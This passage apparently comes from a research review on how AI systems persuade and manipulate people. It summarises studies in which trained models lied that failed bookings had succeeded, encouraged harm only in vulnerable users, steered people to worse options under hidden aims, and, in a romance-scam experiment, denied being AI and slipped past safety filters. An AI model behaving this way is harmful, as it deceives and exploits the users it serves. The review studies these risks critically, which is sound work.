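Putting more weight on belief lowered full acceptance, to 30.0% with λ at 1 and to 19.2% when the researchers removed the final reward. Questions about the target's worries raised belief the most but had no significant link with acceptance. Messages that spelled out who would do what by when were associated with a 16-point higher chance of acceptance, yet scored worst on belief. An agent rewarded only for raising belief learns to make the target feel understood without getting a commitment.

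The advantage over outcome-only training is probably real but may be smaller than it looks. Liu and colleagues did only one training run per setting, and the outcome-only run improved from 21.7% to 35.8% between the two checkpoints they tested, so it might have kept improving. Both versions also learned from whole conversations, so the comparison shows the value of better feedback rather than a longer horizon.

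The trained persuader asked an open question in about 80% of its opening messages, then moved on to plans and requests in the middle of the conversation. Liu and colleagues say the model learned this pattern without explicit instruction about phases. But they told every persuader in its prompt to "diagnose first", and the strategy rating rewarded doing so. The trained agent also used fewer turns, averaging 5.7 compared with 8.1 for the untrained one.

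The reward did not account for whether the persuader's statements were true or whether the target felt pressured. The acceptance rates therefore measure persuasion, an unknown part of which may be manipulation.

### The incentive to change the person

A persuader trained in this way tries to win agreement to one proposal. An agent that serves the same person for longer, like the recommender system described earlier, may gain more by changing what that person wants. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, work this argument out with a decision process in which the person's state of mind, θ_t, can change. One natural objective is to maximise

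Σ R_θt(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})

over H steps, so that the person as they are at each step does the scoring. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on future clicks are effectively doing this.

In their example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He dislikes them at first, so the system loses 100 points the first time it shows them. That first showing also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, so the system gains 100 points each time after that. The total is 0 after two steps and 100 after three. For any horizon longer than two steps, the best policy is to convert Bob, although he would have objected at the start.

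Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for a person with two possible states of mind, where the system can permanently change the person from one to the other. If the average reward per step after the change is higher than the system could ever get without it, then every optimal policy makes the change when the horizon is long enough. This is because any reward lost in making the change is lost only once, while the extra reward keeps accumulating.

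The theorem applies to good influence too, because it counts any departure from how the person would have developed had the system done nothing. A patient teacher's effect on a student would count. A longer horizon can also remove a reason to influence someone. Clickbait wins a click now but reduces trust later, so a recommender with a short horizon uses it, while one with a long horizon may not. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon removes every incentive to influence people. A long horizon makes slow manipulation possible and often rewarding, but some manipulation is rewarded immediately.

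In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) found many cases of immediate manipulation after training Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with ordinary safety training, to earn a thumbs-up from simulated users. The model learned to tell users that failed bookings had succeeded. Acting as a therapist, it learned to encourage drug use or violence in users who wanted encouragement.

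The researchers then made most of the therapy users give sensible feedback. Even when only 2% rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to identify them from their background descriptions and behaved properly with the rest. Those descriptions portrayed the vulnerable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the result also held when the descriptions did not mention gullibility. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, the model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored no worse than the original. The manipulation was hard to find because it affected few users, and it did not need to be spread over several turns.

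Trying to filter out harmful behavior sometimes made it subtler. When another model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the booking agent stopped lying that bookings had succeeded and instead learned to talk users out of booking, for example by casting doubt on the trip.

These conversations lasted only one or two turns, though one of the four settings had a delayed payoff. In it, the agent could encourage a user to try something harmful and then get better feedback after the user had enjoyed it. By design, the simulated users always enjoyed it, which the researchers admit is unrealistic. Williams and colleagues also tried horizons of up to ten steps and saw no significant increase in harm. They blame unstable training, so the result is weak evidence about what a better method would produce. Their experiments show that a model can learn to manipulate selectively without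 a long horizon, but they don't establish what a long one would add.

### Stronger models and extra turns

How much an agent gains from a longer conversation depends on the model. *Ψ-Bench* (Han, Du and colleagues, 2026) had five models debate a simulated person for six turns, and a judge model scored the persuasive effect after each turn. The stronger models' scores kept rising throughout, while the weaker models' scores levelled off earlier. Small models sometimes repeated their arguments.

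Better planning would explain this pattern, but so would knowing more arguments or better remembering what the listener had said. Scores for tailoring the argument to the listener stopped rising before scores for persuasive effect did, so the later gains in persuasion probably had little to do with understanding the listener better.

Knowing the target from the start did help. Han and colleagues gave ten models the simulated person's full profile and told them to plan around it, which raised the average effect by 18%. They also gave two of the models a very different person's profile, and one did slightly better than with no profile while the other did worse. This suggests that accurate information mattered more than the planning it was meant to support.

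Some researchers are now extending the timescale from turns to years. *MERIT* (Kirti, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent for yearly car-insurance renewals that records which tactics worked on each customer, and why, and consults that record the next time they talk. The agent can use what worked last year without choosing today's message for its effect next year, so its long memory doesn't imply long-horizon planning.

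### How far simulated targets can be trusted

Nearly all the targets in these experiments were language models, and an agent trained against a simulation can learn its quirks. Lewis and colleagues did test their agents on people, and most of the benefit of planning disappeared. Their simulated partner was primitive by current standards, but newer ones have problems too. In Zeng and colleagues' sample dialogue, the chatbot asks the simulated donor how much it would like to give. The donor replies by asking whether $2 "would feel comfortable for you today", as though it were the fundraiser.

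Liu and colleagues' results also depended on which model played the target. On a subset of 60 scenarios, their persuader won full acceptance 75% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and 45% against Claude Haiku 4.5. Characters torn between conflicting motives accepted in 12.5% of cases when Qwen3-14B played them and 62.5% when GPT-5.6 Luna did, so we can't tell from these results which kinds of people would be hard to persuade. The persuader still beat the models without this training against all three targets, so it had learned more than how to exploit the weaknesses of a single model.

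In a small direct check by Han and colleagues, five people described themselves and debated a persuader in 50 conversations, and simulated versions of the same people debated it too. The average persuasive effect was similar, at 4.9 out of 9 with people and 4.8 with the simulations, but the correlation across individual conversations was only about 0.45. The simulations therefore matched the average fairly well but were a poor guide to any particular conversation, where a planner must judge whether to wait or to ask. A model scored even the human conversations from their transcripts, so the scores are not participants' own reports of whether they had changed their minds.

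## Does reasoning before each message persuade better?

A model that writes out its reasoning before each message can use it to plan. It can work out what the target believes, decide what to hold back and prepare a later request. If planning makes a persuader more effective, turning this reasoning on should help. This is easier to test when the reasoning is hidden from the target, because it can then change the target's mind only by improving the message. If the target can read the reasoning, it also makes the message longer and adds arguments, so any gain in persuasion is weak evidence that planning helped.

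### Hidden and visible reasoning

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Rambling?*, tested both kinds, with models as persuaders and as targets. They mainly used MMLU, a large set of four-choice exam questions. They kept the questions the target had answered correctly, then told the persuader to assume that a particular wrong answer was true and argue for it in a single message. The persuader succeeded if the target switched to that answer.

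Three of the persuaders could run with or without written reasoning. When the target saw only the final message, reasoning lowered the success rate by 8.7 percentage points for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.4 for Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, and raised it by 1.7 for Tencent's Hunyuan-7B. Zhao and colleagues suspect that reasoning led the persuaders to include conflicting points in their messages. That is plausible, since careful reasoning about a false answer may reveal that it is false. This problem might not arise in sales or in disputes over opinions.

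Reasoning helped the targets more than the persuaders. Targets that reasoned before answering gave in less often, by 3.4 points when the persuader's reasoning was hidden from them and by 10.4 points when they could read it.

Showing the persuader's reasoning raised success by 21 points on average. To find out why, the researchers replaced the reasoning with other text in one pair of models, with Hunyuan as the persuader and the small Qwen2.5-7B as the target. The replacement text was exactly as long as the original, except when it was another model's reasoning.

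| What the target saw besides the message | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 46.3% |
| The persuader's own reasoning | 65.8% |
| Padding (filler symbols without meaning) | 62.3% |
| Random tokens | 61.6% |
| The conclusion, repeated | 70.9% |
| Another model's reasoning on the same question | 32.4% |

Padding raised success by 16 points, about 82% of the 19.5-point gain from real reasoning. Success rose from 47.0% with 20 tokens of padding (a token is a word or part of one) to 67.8% with 1,000. Stating the conclusion once, within enough padding to match the usual length of the reasoning, brought success to about 73%. Content still mattered somewhat, because another model's reasoning made the message less convincing than no reasoning did.

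Hidden reasoning did not raise success, and filler reproduced most of the gain from visible reasoning. We would expect neither result if better plans persuaded better. More capable persuaders also weren't clearly more successful than weaker ones.

### Why tests on models can't settle the question

A persuader with only one message has no later turn to plan for, so a planner faces the same task as a myopic agent. Reasoning can improve the argument, but the persuader can't ask a question first or save a request for later. The persuaders are also 2025 models, and current models reason far better.

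Models also change exam answers for reasons that are unlikely to sway a person, such as several hundred filler symbols. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) had eight models answer multiple-choice questions and then challenged their answers. The models accepted a challenge more often when it came with detailed reasoning, even if that reasoning led to a wrong answer. They also accepted an argument more often when a user made it in a follow-up message than when they saw it beside their own answer for comparison. Casual remarks persuaded them more often than formal critiques, even when the remarks included little justification. People may share some of these weaknesses.

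A different experiment does compare replies with and without looking ahead. *Prompt-Based Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Goal-Oriented Dialogue Policy Planning* (2023) describes GDP-Zero, a system that simulates how an appeal for donations might continue before it chooses the next reply. Its designers generated replies at 154 points in 20 existing conversations. ChatGPT, used as the judge, chose the planned reply in up to 59.32% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference. Because it compared single replies in finished conversations, the test can't show whether the planned replies would have raised more money.

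### Telling a model which strategy to use

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models. To vary the persuader's strategy, the researchers gave each model one of eight instructions at random. The basic instruction was only to be as persuasive as possible. Others were to tell stories, to appeal to the person's moral values, or to supply facts and evidence. Another was to use "deep canvassing", in which the persuader first draws out the other person's views and experiences, listens without judging, and argues later.

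Supplying information worked best, shifting opinion by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction. Deep canvassing, the closest of the eight approaches to a patient plan, did significantly worse than the basic instruction. This is evidence against patience as a general strategy, but not against planning, because a planner would choose when to be patient. The conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes, and participants could leave after two turns, so an approach that delays its argument had little time to work.

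Each additional checkable claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of opinion change, but the same experiments suggest that persuasion depends on more than the number of claims. The researchers trained a model to predict how far a participant's opinion would shift, given the conversation so far. At every turn, the persuader drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the largest predicted shift. For two open-weight models, this increased opinion change by 2.3 points. It also added about 1.15 claims per conversation, but at 0.3 points each, those would account for only about 0.35 points of the increase.

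Picking replies well therefore seems to help, and the method may involve some foresight. Participants rated the issue only before and after the conversation, so the predictor could have learned to score a reply highly for what it made possible later. The experiment didn't include a version based only on immediate effects, so it is unknown how much foresight contributed. The average gain was only 0.6 points among models that commercial developers had already trained extensively.

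The advantage of the information instruction is less general than it first appeared. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, used the same instruction with American participants. In their first experiment, it cut GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points, measured by the share of people who took the chatbot's side. It changed the effects of the three other models by less than two points. An instruction that helps one model can evidently hinder another, so comparing strategies partly means comparing how well models carry them out.

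### AI against debaters and canvassers

The largest comparison of AI with skilled human persuaders also used the information instruction. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants. They did not tell participants whether their partner was human. In the first three experiments, the persuader argued for one of ten British policy positions in a text chat that typically lasted six turns and 14 minutes.

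AI shifted opinion 8.2 points more than ordinary online workers did, 5.6 more than the best performers from a persuasion tournament, and 5.9 more than professional canvassers. The hardest opponents were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They chose the topics themselves, averaged eight hours of paid research, and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. AI still shifted opinion 4.6 points more than they did (95% interval 3.1 to 6.1).

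Forty-three of the debaters then returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI, see which of their own conversations had changed minds, and look up what the AI would have written at any point in them. Their effect rose by only 1.0 point, which may be chance (−0.5 to 2.5). If the AI had been winning through a conversational strategy that experts could recognise and copy, coaching would probably have helped more, although eight hours may be too short to learn it.

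The researchers also limited the AI to roughly human speed and message length. It normally wrote 294 words per message with almost no delay. Under the limits, it averaged 55 words and waited about 92 seconds. Its effect fell by 4.2 points, or about 30%, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, −1.7 to 1.6). Conversations still averaged 6.4 turns, so the AI had as many turns to plan over as before.

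### The explanation by volume of information

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI's advantage to the quantity of information it delivered. The limits on speed and length cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Participants' ratings of how much they had learned and how strong the arguments were each fell by about 12 points, while their sense of being understood fell by about 7. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The relationship was logarithmic, so an increase from 5 claims to 10 was associated with the same gain in persuasion as an increase from 20 to 40.

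In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, length alone was enough to persuade a model. With people, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words. Persuaders who said they relied on stories, shared values or careful listening were no more effective than those who led with facts.

The researchers offer several possible reasons why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim may add a little, or people may take a long list of arguments as a sign of a strong case. Or a persuader who makes many claims may be more likely to hit on the one that matters to the listener. In that case, volume substitutes for planning, because a fast writer can send all the arguments instead of asking questions to find the right one.

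This explanation fits less well with the tie between the coached debaters and the slowed-down AI. Coaching increased the number of claims the debaters made per conversation by 54%, or about 1.6, which implies a total of between four and five. The AI made about 12 and was no more persuasive. The debaters also needed fewer turns, 4.7 on average. Each of their claims seems to have been more persuasive, perhaps because they picked better arguments or adapted them to the listener. Planning could have helped with either. The researchers estimated that people were 1.4 points more persuasive than AI at an equal number of claims, though the interval just included zero (−0.1 to 3.0).

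None of these experiments varied planning, so they can't rule out that it helps. Every AI persuader on policy questions had the same kind of instruction, and the restricted AI changed in both speed and length, so even those two effects are hard to separate. The results do show that AI can beat experts, by a margin that volume can largely account for. The conversations were also short, and covert persuasion over weeks could work differently.

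### Donations

In the fourth experiment, participants talked about Save the Children with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Participants could then donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a conversation about something unrelated, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

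Volume is a less clear explanation for this result. The researchers told Claude to concentrate on facts about what an individual donation achieves, citing earlier work in which information-dense conversations were less effective at getting people to take political action. Participants also rated Claude well above the canvassers for leading them from smaller commitments to larger ones, a tactic that unfolds over several turns. But they rated Claude higher on all 14 questions about its methods, so they may simply have been reporting that it had convinced them.

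These effects faded. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

### What better questions might add

The persuasion game described earlier, in which o3 had to reveal some facts and withhold others, hints at how much a planner could gain. In a third version, Moore and colleagues let human targets judge the proposals by their own values. When o3 couldn't see what the target knew or valued, it won 43% of games, compared with 37% for human persuaders. As before, it asked few questions and revealed about twice as many facts as the humans did.

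When o3 could see that information from the start, it won 94% of its games. A persuader that asked the right questions first might therefore have done much better. The evidence for this is thin, because the two figures rest on 23 and 18 games and the difference was no longer significant when the researchers relaxed their rules for excluding games. Still, the result suggests that o3 could have gained more from planning than it did.

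The researchers also calculated how a perfectly rational target would have responded to the same disclosures. In the version where people played targets with assigned values, o3 persuaded 51% of them in the games where it had to discover those values, but its disclosures would have persuaded the rational target in only 2% of those games. Some people may have gone along with the persuader's choice when they had nothing to lose by it. So o3's success came mostly from how people respond in conversation, and little of it from which facts o3 chose to disclose.

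### Accurate statements and false conclusions

Persuading people with a large volume of claims does not have to be honest. In the 2026 experiments with debaters and canvassers, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether participants felt their partner had lied. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested directly whether a chatbot can lead people towards false beliefs. Each of 3,996 Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then discussed it with a chatbot that argued either for or against it.

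OpenAI's GPT-4o, when allowed to invent evidence, raised belief in the theory by 11.9 points out of 100 when it argued for the theory and lowered belief by 12.9 points when it argued against it. A version with its safeguards removed had similar effects. Participants rated the chatbot that promoted the theory as more informative and less adversarial than the one that debunked it. After a second chatbot corrected the false claims, belief fell below its starting level.

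The researchers then told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The effect of promoting a conspiracy theory dropped by roughly two-thirds, to 4.6 points, while debunking remained about as effective as before. Part of the drop came from the 14.8% of conversations in which GPT-4o failed to argue for the theory, often because the accurate facts led it to argue against it. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. When GPT-4o did argue for the theory, it kept 64% of its earlier effect. The instruction therefore worked partly by making the model less likely to mislead, and a persuader determined to mislead would have lost only about a third of its influence.

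Under this instruction, only 5.9% of the claims that supported the theory were clearly false, down from 22.8%. The model could still mislead by paltering, which means choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context, much as the bank chatbot did in the opening example. The experiment doesn't show whether GPT-4o arranged its facts over several turns or picked each one because it sounded supportive at the time.

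Costello and colleagues also tested four newer models, again allowing them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. Claude had the largest effect even though it made the smallest share of false claims of the three (41%, compared with 82% for Grok and 89% for Gemini). The newer models wrote about twice as much per conversation as GPT-4o, which fits the volume explanation, but they also differed from it in many other ways. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories it was told to promote, and belief fell by 14.0 points.

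### The missing experiment

No experiment with human targets seems to have compared the same model with and without hidden reasoning, keeping all else equal. The strategy experiments changed what the persuader was supposed to do, and Moore and colleagues compared o3 with people rather than with a version of o3 that did not reason. A proper test would also have to hold message length and the number of claims constant, because a model that reasons might otherwise persuade better only by saying more.

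Such a test would need to measure opinion during the conversation as well as at the end. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) uses a suitable design, in which people exchange up to ten messages each with a persuader and rate their support for a proposition after every message they receive. These ratings could show whether an early question that changes nobody's mind makes a later argument more effective. If that happened more often when the model could reason in private, it would be good evidence that planning helps persuade people.

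## Hidden aims: one conversation, eight weeks, and trust built before a request

Most of the persuaders described so far argued openly for a position, but the bank chatbot in the opening example presented its sales pitch as ordinary advice. Hiding an aim can help a persuader, since people rarely look for weak points in advice they have no reason to distrust. It also leaves less time for the argument, because a covert persuader has to keep answering the questions people ask. Whether the benefit outweighs the lost time seems to depend on how long the persuader has, and on whether the goal is a change of opinion or a single act.

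### One conversation with a biased adviser

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), Sabour, Liu and colleagues gave 233 people three hypothetical decisions each. The decisions were either financial, such as which product to buy, or emotional, such as how to settle a conflict. Each had four options, one of which the researchers had designed to be the best. Participants rated the options, discussed them with an AI adviser, and rated them again. Some participants had a neutral adviser. Others had one with hidden instructions to promote one of the worse options, and the rest had one with those instructions plus a list of psychological tactics such as charm and guilt.

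The hidden aim was a score, according to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), which describes the version published in *PNAS* in September 2026. Under the prompt, the model would earn 100 points if the user ended up with the target option, 50 for another bad option and none for the best one. Conversations ran for at least ten turns, and the advisers had each participant's personality profile. The score resembles the end-of-conversation rewards in the negotiation experiments, except that it was only described in the model's prompt.

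| Adviser | Switched to a worse option (financial) | Switched to a worse option (emotional) | Participants who mentioned ulterior motives (financial) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral | 28.3% | 12.8% | 0% |
| Hidden aim | 61.4% | 42.3% | 13.2% |
| Hidden aim and tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% | 28.9% |

A hidden aim roughly doubled the rate of harmful switches in the financial scenarios and tripled it in the emotional ones. The exact size of the financial effect is uncertain because the abstract gives 62.3% and 35.8%, while the results section gives 61.4% and 28.3%. The choices were hypothetical, so participants lost nothing by following bad advice.

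The psychological tactics made no measurable difference to how many people switched, but they may have made the adviser easier to catch. Nobody asked the participants about ulterior motives, but 11 of 38 raised the subject when the adviser had the tactics, compared with 5 of 38 when it didn't. Chance could explain that difference. Most participants in both groups still called the adviser helpful (86.8% without the tactics and 78.9% with them, compared with 97.5% for the neutral adviser).

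When the model had a list of tactics, it mostly picked pleasant ones. In the emotional scenarios, it tried to make the user feel good in 45.8% of its messages. In the financial scenarios, it diverted the user's attention in 23.1% of messages, but invented information in only 3.9% and created urgency in 3.0%. Compliments and changes of subject are common in honest conversation too, so few of these messages would stand out on their own.

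*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment whose result is harder to interpret. Each of 1,035 British and American participants chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and discussed it with GPT-4o for five to ten exchanges. In two of the six conditions, the model had no hidden aim. In the other four, it had manipulative tactics to draw on and a hidden aim, either harmful (such as commercial gain) or benevolent. In half of the six conditions, the model was given the participant's profile. Before and after the conversation, participants rated a related statement from 0 to 100, for instance that investing more money is generally a good thing even when the risk is high.

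The ratings moved by an average of about 16 points in either direction, which is weak evidence of manipulation. The median change was close to zero and the standard deviation was about 22 points. If the changes followed a bell curve centred on zero, their average size would be about 18 points even with no overall shift in one direction. Some movement occurs without manipulation, because people think a question over or place a slider less carefully the second time. An effect of the hidden aims would appear as a difference in direction between the conditions, which an average of absolute changes can't show.

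Language models that read the transcripts predicted part of the movement, with correlations between 0.38 and 0.46, while existing detectors of manipulative tactics predicted almost none of it. GPT-4o's predictions were best (0.54) when the persuader had both a harmful aim and the participant's profile. Shen and colleagues suggest that persuasion was more overt in that condition and therefore easier to detect.

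Sabour and colleagues may have found a clearer effect because their participants were choosing between unfamiliar options and needed a recommendation. People have had years to form many of the beliefs in Shen and colleagues' experiment, such as whether companies act in their users' interests.

Neither experiment included an adviser that admitted its aim, so we can't tell how much the secrecy contributed. Two other experiments from 2026 varied what people knew, with different results. In *Just the Facts*, researchers had a chatbot argue against conspiracy theories and told one group beforehand that it would try to persuade them. Belief in that group still fell by 9.1 points. The difference from the standard version was about 1.8 points, well within the margin of error.

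*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes a test in which 1,500 people in Britain talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. The chatbot was the same in every group, and disclosing its persuasive intent reduced its effect. People may discount a campaign's arguments more readily than evidence about a conspiracy theory. If so, persuaders gain the most from hiding their aims when those aims would make people most skeptical.

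### Eight weeks of covert argument

Eight weeks of covert persuasion changed attitudes far less than a single open conversation. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. In one group, the chatbot covertly argued against each person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them then had a single, openly persuasive conversation. The covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these shifts were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

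The covert effect may well be zero. If the three groups were equal in size, a simple comparison between two groups would have a margin of error of almost 0.09 standard deviations, though adjusting for people's earlier views would narrow it. Even the top of the resulting range, about 0.12, is only a third of the open conversation's effect.

An average of 0.034 standard deviations could mean that covert persuasion is powerful but rarely happens, or that it happens often but barely works. If one person in ten had a covert conversation that worked as well as the open one, and everybody else never mentioned the policy, the average would be 0.036. If instead everyone encountered the covert arguments once a week, each occasion would have added only about 0.004 standard deviations, roughly 1% of the open conversation's effect.

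Fading probably explains little of the gap. If the AI's effect in the policy experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues faded at a constant rate, it halved every 1.8 to 3.6 months. At that rate, an argument from the first day of Kalla's experiment would have kept 50% to 70% of its effect by the end, and later arguments would have kept more. Opinions may drift back faster in the first few weeks, but fading would still leave most of a tenfold difference unexplained.

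A likelier reason is that users saw too little argument. A chatbot that argues openly can devote every message to the policy, and in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, persuaders who made more claims had larger effects. When a user asks for help with a tax return, a covert persuader can add perhaps a sentence or two of argument before the reply looks odd, and the user may skim anything that isn't about tax. Many people also rarely discuss economic policy with a chatbot. This explanation is conjecture, and testing it requires knowing how often the topic came up and what the chatbot wrote when it did.

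The two forms of persuasion differed in timing as well as secrecy. The open persuasion took place in one conversation at the end of the eight weeks, so its effect had less time to fade. Testing a single covert conversation of the same length would show how much of the gap comes from hiding the aim.

The experiment also did not test planning. The chatbot waited for the topic to arise, which a myopic agent with a hidden goal could do equally well. A planning agent might have steered ordinary conversations towards the policy, or spent the first weeks learning which arguments a particular user would accept. Kalla's result is good evidence against the idea that occasional covert nudges add up to a large change of opinion, but we don't know what effect a planning agent would have over eight weeks.

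### Getting people to listen

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because researchers assign participants to an openly persuasive conversation, while a chatbot can't force its users into one. Simon (2026) similarly argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them.

Campaign costs support the same conclusion. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 by chatbot and $100 by traditional methods, once the cost of reaching people is included. A chatbot can produce arguments for almost nothing, but on this estimate it cuts the cost of persuasion by only a quarter to a half, presumably because the campaign still has to find listeners.

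Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that every campaign and intelligence agency can use persuasive models, yet there is no evidence of them working in real-world use. By itself, this is a weak argument about covert persuasion, since a chatbot that changed minds in private would leave few public traces. Kalla's experiment is stronger evidence because it measured people's attitudes directly.

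The experiment is less reassuring about people who do listen. Participants who had used an ordinary chatbot for eight weeks still moved by 21 points after one open argument, so an operator who found a way to start that conversation could have a large effect. Even one percentage point could decide a close election, if the effect is real and a widely used chatbot pushed everyone in the same direction.

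### Trust spent on one request

A persuader who wants money or access needs the target to say yes only once, so it doesn't have to shift an opinion week by week. Suppose Kalla's chatbot had spent the eight weeks being helpful, without mentioning economic policy, and had then asked its users to install a program. A survey of their political attitudes the day before the request would have found no effect, even though the chatbot might by then have had considerable influence over them. The result of that one yes can also outlast the persuasion, since money sent to a thief is usually gone, while an opinion may drift back over the following months.

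Some evidence suggests that attachment to a chatbot grows with use. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025) presented research from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In studies that followed people over time, participants sought more AI companionship while enjoying it less. Chatbots with moderate relationship-seeking behavior created the strongest attachment.

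Salespeople have long used a related technique called the foot in the door. They ask for something small and, once the customer agrees, ask for what they really want. Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser demonstrated the effect in experiments published in 1966. A common explanation is that people who have agreed once come to see themselves as willing to help, and then act accordingly. Later reviews have found a small average effect that varies a good deal between experiments. The technique differs from building rapport because it depends on the target having already granted a request.

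Romance-baiting scams build trust first and then ask for increasing amounts of money. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed five victims and 145 insiders from scam operations in Southeast Asia, many of them trafficking survivors. The workers send large numbers of casual opening messages, then chat daily with people who reply for weeks or months, gradually bringing up investment. Once a victim trusts them, a senior specialist takes over and steers the victim to a fake trading platform. The platform shows early gains and often pays out real money before the scammers press for larger sums. These payouts probably work better than an ordinary foot-in-the-door request because they also give the victim false evidence that the investment is sound.

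The scammers drop people who have little money, reply rarely or keep raising doubts. This fits the earlier signature example, in which patience worked only with targets who were likely to stay. Because of this selection, victims' losses, which often reach tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars, are a poor guide to how an average person would respond.

All 34 syndicate insiders interviewed from late 2024 onward reported using ChatGPT every day, for example to translate messages or draft replies. None described a scam in which a language model handled the whole trust-building stage. Insiders said forced labour was still cheaper.

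### A week with an AI partner

Gressel and colleagues tested whether a model could build the trust by itself. For seven days, 22 volunteers chatted on WhatsApp with two partners, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each. One partner was an AI agent that used Claude Sonnet 3.7 for conversation, though the volunteers did not know this. The other was a person from the university with six hours of training. Both followed agendas based on scam playbooks. On the seventh day, each partner asked the volunteers to install a harmless app, and 46% did so for the AI and 18% for the human. The volunteers also reported more trust in the AI overall (p = 0.007).

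Ten people complied with the AI and four with the human. That difference would be significant on a standard test for paired answers only if all four who complied with the human also complied with the AI. The AI recommended a productivity app and the human a puzzle app, so some of the difference may reflect which app people preferred. The trust scores are stronger evidence, but they come from the same 22 people, after 10 of the 32 who enrolled had dropped out.

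No comparison group received the request on the first day, so the experiment can't show how much the week of trust-building contributed to agreement with the request. The daily minimum of 15 minutes also removed the main risk of a long-term plan, that the target loses interest and leaves.

The AI's advantage may have come more from attention than from strategy. Volunteers sent 70% to 80% of their messages to it. It replied within minutes, and one of its components restarted the conversation after long silences if the volunteer seemed open to more. One volunteer called it a very good listener, and another said its company was almost addictive.

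The agent had little long-range planning to do because its designers had prepared an agenda for each of the seven days. Its software loaded the day's agenda and summaries of the earlier chats, and the language model wrote replies to fit. A manipulative plan can therefore run for a week even if the model plans only its next reply. Limiting a model's own planning would not stop that kind of manipulation.

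Some volunteers suspected they were talking to a machine, but nearly all of them accepted the agent's denials. When it forgot a volunteer's name, it apologised for being forgetful. The researchers also tested the agent's instructions on Claude 3.7, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro by asking each model 100 times whether it was an AI, and they never got an admission.

After the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identified which one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight. The clues may also have been noticeable all along, with people needing a reason to look for them and a second partner for comparison. Cicero, too, went unnoticed only among players who had not been warned about a bot.

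### What the safety filters missed

Commercial safety filters also failed to recognise romance-baiting. Gressel and colleagues could not ethically send real scam conversations to outside companies, so they had GPT-4.1 write 250 week-long dialogues that ended before any financial exploitation. They ran each message through three filters and counted a dialogue as flagged if any message triggered a filter.

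OpenAI's filter flagged 18.8% of the dialogues, but on inspection every flag was a false alarm. In one case it classed an affectionate remark about the other person's awkwardness as harassment. Meta's Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged 2.0% and Google's Perspective 1.6%. Each dialogue has 30 to 50 turns a day for a week, which gives a filter hundreds of chances to make a mistake. If its errors were independent, a false alarm on about one message in 1,300 would be enough to flag 18.8% of the dialogues.

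Llama Guard did flag 97.6% of the tax scams and 75.6% of the e-commerce scams in the same test, so it can detect fraud when a scammer makes threats or demands money. OpenAI's filter and Perspective flagged none of these more direct scams either, because their makers designed them mainly to catch toxic language. Their failure to flag romance-baiting is therefore not evidence that building trust slowly makes a scam harder to detect.

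Llama Guard's failure is more informative, but it has two possible explanations. The friendly messages may have concealed an ongoing scam, or they may have contained nothing a filter should flag, since the dialogues stopped before anyone asked for money. Running the filter on complete scams, including the request for money, would help distinguish between these explanations.

### An attempt on a real software project

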